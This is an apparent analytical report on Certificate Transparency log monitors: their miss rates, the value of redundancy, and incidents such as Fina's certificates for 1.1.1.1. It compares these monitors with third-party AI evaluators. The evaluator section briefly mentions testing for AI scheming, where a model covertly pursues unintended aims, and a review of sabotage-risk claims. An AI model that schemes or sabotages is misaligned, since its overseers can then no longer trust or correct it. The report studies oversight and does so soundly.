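# Checking the checkers: monitors in Certificate Transparency and third-party AI evaluators

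## What log monitors and AI evaluators do

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), written at Google, set out the original specification. The logs make bad certificates visible but do not prevent anyone from issuing them, so the system relies on outside parties, called monitors, to read the logs and notice them. Nothing in CT checks whether the monitors do this well, and the design depends on there being many of them.

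Third-party AI evaluators are organisations outside an AI developer that test its models or examine its safety claims. Like log monitors, they are outsiders whom others trust to notice when something is wrong. Whether it is reasonable to rely on there being many evaluators, as people do with monitors, depends first on what each group does.

### The path of one certificate

When a browser opens a secure connection, it must verify that the cryptographic key it receives belongs to the website and not to someone intercepting the connection. Browsers rely on certificate authorities (CAs) for this. A CA checks that an applicant controls a domain, for instance by asking the applicant to publish a random value in the domain's DNS records, and then signs a certificate that ties the domain to the applicant's key.

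Browsers trust hundreds of top-level CAs, and each is a single point of failure (Treitz and Künnemann, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, 2026). If a CA issues a certificate to someone with no right to represent the domain, that person can impersonate the site and read its traffic. In 2011 an intruder broke into the CA DigiNotar and issued at least 531 such certificates, including ones for Google, Skype and the CIA. More than 300,000 internet addresses in Iran were exposed, according to Stanford's lecture slides *Certificate Transparency*. The fraud was discovered because Chrome had a built-in list of the keys to expect for certain sites, but few sites had this protection.

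Issuing a certificate for example.com takes more steps under CT, which the Certificate Transparency project's website describes. After checking control of the domain, the CA drafts a precertificate, which holds everything the final certificate will hold, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log confirms that the signatures lead back to a CA on its list, since otherwise anyone could flood it with junk. It then immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The precertificate is needed because the final certificate has to contain the SCTs, and a log cannot sign an SCT for something it has not yet seen. The CA then puts the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the owner of example.com, whose server presents it to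 every browser that connects.

The browser checks the CA's signature, the signatures on the SCTs, and the number of SCTs, which must be at least two in Chrome and Safari. It does not query the log to confirm that the certificate is there. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022) explains that such a query would identify the certificate and therefore the website, so a log that received these queries would gradually collect the user's browsing history.

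Meanwhile, the entry appears in the logs. Monitors such as crt.sh and Cert Spotter download every new entry from the logs they follow and search for the domains their users care about. If the owner of example.com has signed up for alerts, the monitor sends one. If the owner never ordered the certificate, the next step is to ask the CA to revoke it. Owners could in principle read the logs themselves, but the logs already held billions of entries in 2022, and CAs now issue tens of millions of certificates a day.

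### What a log can prove about itself

A public log would be of little use if its operator could secretly delete an entry after an attack. CT logs guard against this with a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint (32 bytes in CT), and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

Take a log with four certificates, numbered 0 to 3. The log hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains:

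- a, b, c and d are the hashes of certificates 0, 1, 2 and 3
- g is the hash of a and b together, and h is the hash of c and d together
- k, the root, is the hash of g and h together

The operator signs the root and publishes it as a signed tree head. That signature commits the operator to all four certificates and their order, because changing any certificate or the order would change k.

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the tree. For certificate 3, the proof is two hashes, c and g. The person checking already has the certificate and computes d from it. Hashing c with d gives h, and hashing g with h gives k. If k equals the root that the operator signed, certificate 3 is in the log. Doubling the size of the log adds only about one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with a billion entries needs around thirty hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

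An append-only proof shows that a newer tree extends an older one. Suppose a reader saved the tree head when the log held only certificates 0 and 1, and the root was g. To prove that the four-entry tree extends that one, the log needs to send only one hash, h. The reader hashes the saved g with h and gets k, the new root. If the operator had replaced certificate 1 in the meantime, b would have changed and so would g, and the operator could find no h that produces the new root when hashed with the reader's old g.

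Both proofs concern the record and its history. Certificate 3 could be bogus and its inclusion proof would come out just as well.

### Log auditors and monitors

"Auditing the log" can therefore mean checking that the operator keeps the record honestly or reading the record for bad certificates. The specification by Laurie and colleagues assigns both tasks to monitors, which verify the tree and watch for certificates of interest, and it allows an auditor to be a side function of a monitor. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the two roles more sharply. In that paper, a log auditor can produce irrefutable cryptographic evidence that a log misbehaved, while a monitor looks for misissued certificates, which are not conclusive proof of misbehaviour on their own.

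In a hypothetical case, a certificate for mail.example.com appears in a log, issued by a CA that the company has never used. All the signatures are valid, and the log has worked as promised. An attacker may have tricked the CA, or the marketing department may have hired a new email provider last week without telling anyone. A log auditor doesn't check which of these happened, and a monitor can only pass the certificate on to someone at example.com who knows, or can find out, which certificates the company ordered.

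Treitz builds this dependence into the formal model of CT, in which the domain owner gives the monitor the "ground truth" to compare with what it finds in the log. The monitor must therefore find every certificate that names the domain, which is mechanical, and decide whether each one is genuine, which takes judgement. The owner can help only with the second task, so the owner never gets to assess a certificate that the monitor misses.

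### How a log operator can cheat

All of this assumes that monitors and browsers see the same log. Laurie and colleagues identify two ways a log can break this assumption. It can issue an SCT but never add the certificate, so browsers accept a certificate that no monitor will see. It can also show different trees to different readers. A victim's browser might then receive proof that a certificate is in the log, while monitors download a version without it. Both versions can pass append-only checks, because these only compare what a reader sees now with what the same reader saw before.

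Google checks for omitted log entries through SCT auditing in Chrome. In the first design, described in *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020), users who had agreed to share security data with Google sent it a small random sample of the SCTs they encountered, and Google looked for the matching certificates in its own copies of the logs. *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) announced a plan to include everyone who had not switched off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites. In the discussion *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (Wang, 2022), DeBlasio confirmed in 2023 that Chrome worked this way by default.

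The default version tries to hide which site the user visited. Chrome computes a hash that identifies the logged entry and sends Google only the first 20 bits, a length fixed in the source file *sct auditing reporter*. Google returns the hashes of all the entries it knows that begin with those bits, around 1,000 according to the forum post *Certificate Transparency (CT) using NewtonPIR*, and Chrome looks for its own entry in the list. Chrome uploads the certificate, the SCTs and the site's name only if the entry is missing when it should be there. But Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, argued that the number of plausible candidates is closer to two, because most visits go to popular sites. DeBlasio agreed that this was an oversight but still considered the loss of privacy small.

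Chrome's engineers told Lehmkuhl that the browser's sampling rate is 1 in 10,000 and that most users will make few checks or none. Chrome's auditing has caught real failures, including a log called Sabre 2025h1 that missed its deadline for adding entries. DeBlasio's assessment was that it works for unintended faults but is not an effective tool against a targeted attack. Rough arithmetic supports this. If an attacker uses an unlogged certificate against one Chrome user, there is a 0.01% chance that the user's browser samples it. Against 10,000 users, the chance that at least one browser samples it is about 63%, and at the scale of the DigiNotar attack it is close to certain. These figures assume that every victim has auditing switched on and that the attacker does not block the checks, though Stark and Thompson warn that an attacker could.

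Even so, Google thought the mechanism good enough to drop Chrome's requirement that every certificate appear in at least one log run by Google. The change took effect in April 2022 (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*). Users still have to trust Google, now because it does the checking. Firefox and Safari have no SCT auditing, according to Treitz's comparison.

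The proposed remedy for split views is gossip, in which readers of a log compare the signed tree heads they have received. Two conflicting heads signed by the same log are proof of misconduct that anyone can verify. Laurie and colleagues recommended that all clients gossip and left the method to a later document. Thirteen years later, Treitz still describes gossip as an academic proposal. The same analysis finds that plain CT holds the right CA to account only if the logs are honest, that SCT auditing can remove this assumption for the users who take part, and that gossip cannot. Comparing tree heads does not reveal that a promised certificate is missing from a tree on which everybody agrees.

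### Who evaluates AI models, and how

Many writers call third-party AI evaluators "auditors", but this report uses "evaluator" to avoid confusion with log auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve "auditing" for rigorous examination based on deep access to non-public information. They judge that such auditing does not yet exist as a practice. Current third-party evaluators are a small and varied group of organisations.

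Some AI evaluators are government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have both tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. METR and Apollo Research are non-profits. METR concentrates on what models can do autonomously, including AI research, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Others, such as SecureBio in biology and the security firm Irregular, specialise by type of risk.

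The developer decides what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues sort access into levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can send inputs to the model and read the outputs, much as a customer does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's operation, such as its written reasoning. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Separately, a developer can share internal documents, training data or a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse dangerous requests and so better shows its underlying abilities. Most evaluators get black-box access, often for a few weeks or less.

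Developers want different things in return. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three purposes. The first is confirmation of the developer's own work. An evaluator may re-run a test whose result fell just below a danger threshold, or check whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a biological weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. It may also review the whole argument that leads from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. The second purpose is robustness, for which the evaluator uses its own methods, including trying to break the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. The third is supplementation, in which outside specialists such as biologists design tests that the developer lacks the expertise to design.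 This is useful, but closer to consulting than to an independent check.

Evaluators usually report to the developer, and the public sees much less of what they find. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and leave out their methods. Sometimes the evaluator publishes its own account. Evaluations can still lead to changes, as when the two government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

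### Which CT role an evaluator resembles

The literature on CT and the literature on AI evaluation each cover only their own field, so any match between the roles is inferred from their descriptions. Part of an evaluator's work does look like log auditing. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. As with an SCT, an outsider checks whether a definite statement made by someone else is true.

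Monitors and evaluators check in very different ways, though. Anyone who has certificate 3 and the hashes c and g will always compute the same k. An evaluator who repeats a developer's test may get a different result because of a small change in a prompt's wording, a different setting or chance. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that perfect reproducibility may not be possible.

Most of what evaluators do is closer to the work of a monitor, because both judge contents. A monitor helps decide whether a certificate should exist, and an evaluator helps decide whether a model has a dangerous ability or a tendency to misbehave. Checking a signature or hash can't answer either question. Both also need outside knowledge. The monitor needs to know from the domain owner which certificates are genuine, and the evaluator needs a description of what a dangerous ability would look like, which a biologist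 or an experienced hacker may have to write.

Log monitors and AI evaluators are only partly alike. Every monitor can read the same public logs, while an evaluator sees only what the developer allows. For most certificates, someone at the domain knows whether the certificate was authorized, but an evaluator may be looking for an ability that the developer does not know the model has.

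## Why one bad monitor is thought to do little harm

Every monitor can read the same public logs, so a certificate that one monitor misses is still there for the others to find. This is the basic argument for not worrying much about any single monitor. Sun, Lin and colleagues, in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, a paper from 2024, place it within a broader account of trust in CT, which they reduce to two principles:

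- Other parties inspect every centralised component, meaning the CAs and the logs, because software flaws or attacks could make any of them faulty.
- Redundancy or self-interest ensures the correct behaviour of everyone else, meaning log auditors, browsers, domain owners and monitors.

Self-interest is a plausible safeguard for browsers and for website owners who do their own monitoring. A browser that skips its checks exposes its own user, and an owner who reads the logs carelessly puts their own website at risk. A third-party monitor that misses a bogus certificate for example.com loses much less, because the damage falls on example.com and its visitors. For third-party monitors, the argument that one bad monitor does little harm depends mostly on other monitors catching what it misses.

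According to Sun and colleagues, the original design assumed that owners would monitor the logs themselves, but ordinary owners now more commonly use a third party. A monitor had to process about 6 million new log records a day in 2018 and 15 million in 2022, handle malformed certificates, and keep its list of logs up to date. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that any one third-party monitor may return an incomplete answer, but they consider a group of monitors "very likely" to return the complete set. They state this as part of their threat model, without deriving it.

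### Nobody inspects the monitors

Kent (2018), in *Attack and Threat Model for Certificate Transparency*, examined what happens when each party in CT fails or cheats. This draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, expired in April 2019. Kent concluded that CT has no measures for detecting a third-party monitor that misbehaves. Such a monitor doesn't tell the owner about a bogus certificate, whether or not the logs are honest.

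There is no agreed standard of conduct for a monitor to violate. On the working group's mailing list, a participant asked whether crt.sh, one of the best-known search services for certificates, was a monitor at all. Kent (2018), in *WGLC started for draft-ietf-trans-threat-analysis*, replied that it was one according to a draft on monitor behaviour, which had expired without adoption, but not according to the text of the planned second version of CT. When Sun and colleagues reported faults in Google's certificate search, Google said that the service was not a monitor as the CT specification defines one, and that people should not use it for deep security analysis. Someone who counts the available monitors to judge redundancy may therefore be including services whose operators never promised to act as monitors.

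Kent advised domain owners to request monitoring from several sources, since an attacker might compromise a monitor or conspire with it. Owners could also run their own monitors, but Kent expected many websites to find the burden too great. An owner who relies on third-party monitors needs to know which logs each one follows, because a monitor can only find a bogus certificate in those logs. Kent was also unsure whether every monitor would have to accept every owner who asked for protection.

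### Harm to the system and harm to one owner

Suppose an attacker gains control of a CA and issues bogus certificates for ten websites. Each owner relies on one monitor, and each monitor independently has a 30% chance of missing the certificate. On average, three owners will not be alerted. But the chance that all ten certificates go unnoticed is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, and one report is enough to start an investigation of the CA, so in this example one bad monitor matters little for CT as a whole.

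One bad monitor matters a great deal to the owner who chose it. Other monitors have probably downloaded the bogus certificate that it missed, but they lack the owner's information to check it against. MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ* describes this information as a list of the legitimate certificates or of the CAs that the owner uses. Without it, they can't distinguish a bogus certificate for example.com from the millions of other new entries that day.

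An attacker who targets only one website also avoids the risk that another victim's monitor will report the attack. The number of monitors then matters only if the website's owner uses several of them or a stranger happens to notice the attack.

Strangers do sometimes notice. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. This is the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare, which millions of devices use to look up the addresses of websites. Cloudflare operates CT logs and a CT monitor, so it was unusually well placed to protect itself. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains why it nevertheless missed all twelve:

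- Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses.
- Even if it had, Cloudflare had too many certificates to review by hand and had not built good enough filters.
- Because of all this noise, Cloudflare had not switched on alerts for all of its own domains.

Someone raised the issue on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after Fina issued the first certificate. Cloudflare received two more reports through its vulnerability disclosure programme, but staff misclassified both. The right team only learned of the problem on 3 September, from a message to a public mailing list about CT. Fina had already revoked nine of the certificates, some within minutes of issuing them, and revoked the other three on 4 September.

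The consequences seem to have been small. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft did.

Outsiders found in the public record what the owner had missed, which is fairly good evidence that redundancy works for the system as a whole but much weaker evidence that it protects a typical owner. The address 1.1.1.1 is famous, and at least one of the certificates named a fictional company called TEST D.D. A bogus certificate for a small shop would probably attract less attention. Cloudflare considered the detection lucky because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, since most software that uses such lookup services does not require certificates to be logged.

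The case also counts against relying on self-interest. Cloudflare had strong reason to protect its own address and the technical means to do it, but it missed the certificates for a year and a half.

### Positive and negative findings

If a monitor reports an unexpected certificate for mail.example.com, the domain's owner can check this positive finding without trusting the monitor. The monitor can include the certificate in its report, and anyone who has the certificate can verify the CA's signature and ask the log for a proof that the entry is there. A dishonest monitor can't invent such a certificate, because it doesn't have the CA's signing key. The owner can then check its own records to see whether anyone at the company ordered the certificate.

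Now suppose the monitor reports that it found no unexpected certificates for example.com this week. CT has no equivalent of an inclusion proof to show that no certificate in the tree names example.com, because a log stores entries in order of arrival, not by domain. To check the finding, someone would have to download the week's entries and search them again, which is the work the owner hired the monitor to do. Sun and colleagues faced this problem when they tested monitors, because no authority knows the complete set of certificates for a domain.

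An alert service usually sends no email when its monitor has searched every log and found nothing. It also sends none if the monitor crashed or failed to parse a certificate, or if the operator chose to ignore one, so a subscriber who gets no email can't tell which of these happened.

This difference makes redundancy attractive. If four monitors find nothing and a fifth produces a certificate with a valid signature, the certificate exists, and the other monitors don't have to agree. An owner can therefore combine everything its monitors find. A bad monitor that stays silent doesn't reduce that total, as long as the owner doesn't treat its silence as reassurance and drop the others.

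### Silent monitors and false alarms

A bad monitor can also raise false alarms. Kent warns that these could lead a CA to waste time investigating, or even to revoke and replace the owner's real certificate by mistake. But a false alarm is less dangerous than silence, because it gives the owner a definite claim about a particular certificate to check. Treitz leaves false claims by monitors out of the formal model of CT because the domain owner can promptly establish that they are false.

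But too many unnecessary alerts can lead people to ignore them or switch them off. *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* (Yang and Nakarikanti) describes this problem in Cloudflare's alert service for customers, which covers more than 650,000 domains. Cloudflare also obtains certificates on its customers' behalf and renews them up to about six times a year, and every renewal used to trigger an alert. One customer switched the service off on all their sites and wrote of the emails, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." The alerts were accurate, but almost all of them concerned legitimate certificates. Renewals will become more frequent, since the industry has voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate to 47 days by 2029.

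The service has filtered out alerts for certificates that Cloudflare ordered itself since 13 August 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026). When Cloudflare creates a key pair for a new certificate, it now stores a hash of the public key. When a certificate appears in a log, the alert system hashes its public key and sends no alert if the hash matches a stored one. An outside attacker can't easily exploit this, because a certificate with Cloudflare's public key is useless without the matching private key.

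The filter should make customers more likely to read the alerts that remain, but it also gives the monitor a new way to miss a bogus certificate without the customer knowing. Kent advised monitors not to take their list of legitimate certificates from a CA's own database, because they would then miss any bogus certificate for which that CA was responsible. A similar concern applies to Cloudflare, although it is not acting as the CA here. If an intruder ordered a certificate through Cloudflare's own systems, the key would be on record and Cloudflare would probably not alert the customer. A second monitor outside Cloudflare would still send an alert.

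### How much redundancy helps

If one monitor misses a given certificate with probability m, and n monitors miss certificates independently, the probability that all of them miss it is

m^n

Five monitors that each miss 30% of certificates would together catch more than 99.7% of bogus ones, because the probability that all five miss the same certificate is 0.3^5 = 0.00243, or about 0.24%. The 30% figure is pessimistic but not absurd, since the six monitors that Sun and colleagues tested missed between 8.4% and 65.7%.

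The calculation depends heavily on independence. Suppose there is also a common cause, with probability c, that makes every monitor miss the certificate at once. If the common cause is absent, which has probability 1 − c, the monitors still have to fail separately. The total is

c + (1 − c)m^n

With c = 0.05, the result is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00243 = 0.0523, or about 5.2%, which is more than twenty times the figure for independent monitors. The table shows the chance that all monitors miss a certificate when each has a 30% chance of missing it on its own.

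| Number of monitors | No common cause | Common cause with 5% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% |

The comparison is slightly unfair because the common cause also raises each monitor's miss rate. If each monitor's total miss rate stays at 30%, including misses from the common cause, the chance that all five miss the certificate is about 5.1%, so correcting for this barely changes the result.

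Adding monitors can't bring the last column below 5%, and neither can improving them, unless the improvement removes the common cause. With five monitors, even a common cause that affects only about 1 in 400 certificates doubles the chance that all of them miss.

Monitors can fail together from a common cause. If the logs that signed a certificate's SCTs never add the certificate, every monitor will miss it, even if all the monitors work well. The owner can also be a common cause. Someone who follows Kent's advice and subscribes to five monitors may get five emails in the same inbox for every routine renewal. An owner who stops reading them will miss the warnings about a bogus certificate, even if all five monitors found it.

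These figures also need care because a miss rate is an average over ordinary certificates, while an attacker can choose what the bogus certificate looks like. Sun and colleagues found that Entrust's search service was case-sensitive, although domain names are not, so a search for www.facebook.com would not have returned a certificate for WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm. An attacker who knew this could have raised Entrust's chance of missing the certificate from its average to almost 100%. Using several monitors makes such an attack harder, because the attacker has to find a certificate that all of them mishandle. How much harder depends on whether the monitors have the same flaws.

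All of this assumes that n is the number of monitors that watch the owner's domain and can contact the owner. Sun and colleagues counted twelve third-party monitors, two of which had suspended their service. The first row of the table applies to an owner who subscribes to one of them.

### Which guarantees need an honest monitor

Treitz's formal analysis describes more exactly what CT requires from monitors. It uses Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and assumes that the attacker controls the network and that the cryptography is perfect. The main property it tests is accountability, which means that if a browser accepts a bogus certificate, the checks must identify the parties whose misconduct caused this and must not blame anyone innocent. If CT has this property and the checks blame nobody, then no browser has accepted a bogus certificate.

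Plain CT, gossip and SCT auditing differ in whether they need honest logs, but all three need an honest monitor. Tamarin found a counterexample for SCT auditing when the monitor is dishonest:

1. A CA issues a bogus certificate for a domain, and a browser accepts it.
2. The browser sends the certificate to the monitor for auditing.
3. The monitor has already learned from the domain owner which certificates are genuine, so it has everything it needs to recognise this one as bogus.
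4. The monitor does nothing. It neither warns the owner nor blames the CA.

Treitz calls this "sleeping" on the certificate. The attack has succeeded and nobody gets the blame, so a lack of alerts no longer shows that there was no attack. Other parties can't tell whether the monitor ignored the certificate or never received it. Sleeping is deliberate in the model, but a software fault in the monitor could produce the same outcome.

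The counterexample doesn't refute the argument from redundancy. The guarantee applies to each certificate that an honest monitor checks against the owner's information, so an owner with five monitors should need only one of them to be honest and work properly. An owner with only one monitor needs that one to be honest, and CT offers no way to find out whether it is.

SCT auditing in Chrome has no redundancy, because Google is the only monitor. Treitz observes that anyone can become a monitor, but not every monitor can do SCT auditing, because the work involves handling reports from a very large number of browsers without slowing them down. Under Sun and colleagues' first principle, a component this centralised should have an inspector. Treitz proves that signed receipts from the monitor could in principle remove the need to trust it, but presents them only as a possible mechanism, not a worked-out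 proposal.

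## How often monitors miss certificates, and whether they miss the same ones

How well several monitors protect an owner depends on how often each misses a certificate and how much their misses overlap. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) collected the most detailed data on both in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*. In October 2018 they searched five monitors for the certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites, and in January 2019 they did the same for 5,000 less popular ones.

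### Five monitors and 6,000 websites

The monitors were crt.sh, Censys, SSLMate (the company behind Cert Spotter) and the search services of Google and Facebook. Nobody has a complete list of a domain's certificates, so Li and colleagues pooled the certificates returned by any of the five and used the pool as the reference. A monitor's miss rate is the share of the pool it did not return.

The same search can cover different certificates at different monitors. At crt.sh, for instance, users needed one search to find the certificates for a domain and another to find those for its subdomains. The researchers worked out each monitor's rules by trial and error and adapted their searches. They then removed expired certificates and counted a precertificate and its final certificate as one. For the top 1,000 websites, this left 382,051 certificates for 982 domains. The other 18 had no valid certificates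 in the logs.

| Monitor | Missed, top 1,000 sites | Sites with gaps, of 982 | Missed, sites ranked 500,001 to 1 million | Sites with gaps, of 772 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 104 | 0.8% | 11 |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 164 | 0.9% | 15 |
| Censys | 12.6% | 120 | 0.2% | 7 |
| Google | 52.3% | 546 | 6.7% | 73 |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 289 | 6.0% | 160 |

None of the monitors found every certificate. Google's monitor missed more than half of the certificates for the top 1,000 websites, although Google told website owners that they could use it to look up all their certificates.

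The results were much better for ordinary websites. In the least popular group, crt.sh, SSLMate and Censys each missed less than 1% of certificates. Sites in that group averaged about 8 certificates each, compared with 389 for the top 1,000. The 30% miss rate in the earlier example is therefore far too high for a small shop that uses one of these three monitors.

Li and colleagues also tested the monitors on 102 certificates that they had obtained themselves, for 17 of their own subdomains. Four monitors returned every certificate within eight hours, but Facebook's was still missing 21 about three to four weeks later. This test is closer to a monitor's real job, which is to spot new certificates soon after they appear in a log. But the sample is small, so a monitor that misses 1% of certificates would still have about a 36% chance of finding all 102.

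### Why certificates went missing

Li and colleagues could only study the monitors from outside, but they identified several causes:

- **Backlogs:** crt.sh downloaded records faster than it processed them, and some waited for days or even more than a year. In August 2018, its answers were incomplete for 500 of the top 1,000 domains. By late October the backlog had shrunk, and the number was 104.
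- **Interruptions:** Most of the certificates that Censys missed had timestamps from four days in October 2017. Censys thought that a data migration in the summer of 2018 might have caused the gap.
- **Refused domains:** SSLMate rejected searches for amazonaws.com, cloudfront.net, blogspot.com and fbsbx.com. Google returned nothing for two of these.
- **Output limits:** Censys returned at most 25,000 records per search, and Facebook 5,000. Four of the top 1,000 domains had more than 25,000, and 29 had more than 5,000.

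Google's team attributed about 86% of its missing results to a bug in processing precertificates and another 10% to poor handling of underscores in domain names, according to *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the study. Google fixed the precertificate bug in July 2019, after the researchers had begun sending their results to the monitors.

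The 2021 analysis largely rules out reading too few logs as the main reason three of the monitors missed certificates. Ten logs contained 96.6% of the missing certificates. crt.sh, SSLMate and Censys read all ten, but failed to return 19.0%, 61.4% and 15.6% of the missing certificates respectively. Kent's advice to find out which logs a monitor follows is still sensible, but an owner who knows this still knows little about what happens to a certificate after the monitor downloads it.

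All of these figures come from searches, not alerts. An output limit can hide certificates from someone who searches for 40,000 at once, but it would probably not interfere with an alert service that checks each new entry as it arrives. A backlog or a parsing bug would affect both searches and alerts. The miss rates for the top 1,000 websites therefore probably overstate how often an alert service would miss a new certificate.

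### The dispute over SSLMate

Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked a CT mailing list whether anyone had a remedy for these gaps. Andrew Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, replied that there was no credible evidence of a serious problem and that the researchers had misused SSLMate's interface:

- When an answer ran to several pages, they had read only the first.
- Many of the "missing" entries were precertificates that SSLMate leaves out on purpose because it returns the final certificate instead.
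- Their method of matching precertificates to final certificates fails when a CA signs precertificates with a special intermediate certificate. The issuer's name then differs, so one certificate counts as two.
- SSLMate did not refuse the four large domains to protect privacy, as the study stated. Searches of such domains are expensive, so customers have to request access.

According to Ayer, the researchers could not name any certificate that met the browsers' CT rules and was really missing from Cert Spotter. They corrected some of these problems before publication, but not all.

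Ayer has an obvious interest, but his objections are specific, and they are supported by the test with 102 known certificates, all of which SSLMate found. Reading only the first page would also miss the most certificates for domains that have many, and SSLMate's results were worst for those domains. It seems unwise to treat 47.1% as SSLMate's real miss rate. The figures for Google and Censys are more reliable, because both companies acknowledged faults.

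Matt Palmer, another participant in the discussion, thought the remedy was a contract. He argued that a customer has some recourse if a monitor promised complete results and failed to deliver them, but no legitimate complaint if it made no such promise.

### Whether the misses overlap

Li and colleagues published how the pool for the top 1,000 websites grew as they added monitors one at a time. They did not test whether the monitors failed independently, but these figures are enough for a rough test. The calculations below are not theirs. The last column is the product of the individual monitors' miss rates.

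| Monitors pooled | Certificates found | Missed by all of them | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 327,019 | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| and SSLMate | 334,605 | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| and Censys | 373,634 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| and Google | 376,308 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| and Facebook | 382,051 | 0% by definition | 0.15% |

On its own, crt.sh missed about 55,000 certificates. SSLMate found only about 7,600 of these, though it would have found a little over half if its misses had been independent of crt.sh's. Censys found another 39,000, but four monitors together still missed more than three times as many certificates as they would have if their misses had been independent.

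Part of this overlap comes from SSLMate's refusals and from the errors that Ayer described. If SSLMate rejects every search for amazonaws.com, every certificate crt.sh misses for that domain counts as missed by both. The domain has more than 43,000 certificates, so it alone could shift the result noticeably.

The test can also be done without SSLMate's miss rate. Since crt.sh, SSLMate and Censys all missed the same 2.2% of certificates, crt.sh and Censys must have jointly missed at least that share. If their misses were independent, the expected figure would be 14.4% × 12.6% = 1.8%. For crt.sh, Censys and Google, the joint figure is at least 1.5%, compared with 0.95% under independence. The misses still overlap more than independence predicts, but the excess is a good deal smaller than when SSLMate's rate is included.

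A few huge domains also strongly affect these percentages, so it helps to count domains instead. Of the 982 domains, crt.sh returned incomplete results for 104 and Censys for 120. If their gaps were independent, both would be incomplete for about 13 domains. Combining the results from crt.sh, SSLMate and Censys still left gaps for 33 domains, so crt.sh and Censys must both have been incomplete for at least those 33.

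Domain size explains much of this. Of the 226 domains with more than 100 certificates, 68 had gaps at crt.sh and 84 at Censys, whereas smaller domains rarely had gaps at either. If the two monitors failed independently within each size group, we would expect both to have gaps for about 27 domains. That accounts for most of the difference between 13 and 33, although 33 is the minimum overlap. The matching error that Ayer described may account for some of the rest.

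Two monitors can therefore miss the same certificates without sharing any software, staff or data, because some domains are hard for every monitor. But a gap caused by one company's data migration need not appear in other monitors, so a second monitor covers this kind of failure well.

The pool also excludes every certificate that all five monitors missed, because nobody could count those. Including them would raise all the joint miss rates in the table and could not make the misses look independent. There were probably some, since Facebook's monitor missed a third of the pool but still returned 5,743 certificates that no other monitor did, so a sixth monitor might well have found more.

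In October 2018, no monitor could find certificates from five top-level CAs that Microsoft, Apple or Mozilla trusted by default, because no working public log accepted them. Chrome would have rejected these certificates for lack of SCTs, but browsers that did not yet check for SCTs would not have. Li and colleagues raised this with Google's CT team in 2019, and by October 2020 the logs that Apple recognised accepted every CA on an updated list.

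### Symantec and 1.1.1.1

A monitor can have a bogus certificate in its database without the domain's owner knowing. This happened with at least some of the twelve certificates that Fina issued for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted to a Mozilla mailing list on 3 September 2025, listed three of them and linked to their entries in both crt.sh and Censys. The links don't show how soon the two monitors processed the certificates, but the oldest of the three had been valid for more than three months by then. Cloudflare used crt.sh to investigate.

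Within two days of Zhang's message, participants had used the same monitors to find other questionable certificates from Fina, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. The information had been available to anyone who searched for it, so another monitor would have helped only if it had alerted someone who recognised the problem.

The logs exposed a similar mistake much faster in 2015. On 14 September, a CA belonging to the security company Symantec issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs, and *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) made the case public four days after the CA issued it. The precertificate was for an "extended validation" certificate, for which the CA has to check the applicant's identity more thoroughly. Chrome had required CAs to log these certificates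 since January of that year.

Symantec's own investigation found 23 test certificates for domains belonging to Google, Opera and three other organisations. According to Slashdot's *Google Threatens Action Against Symantec After Botched Investigation*, Google quickly found others that Symantec had missed and demanded that Symantec disclose every certificate it issued from then on. Treitz cites the case as a success for CT.

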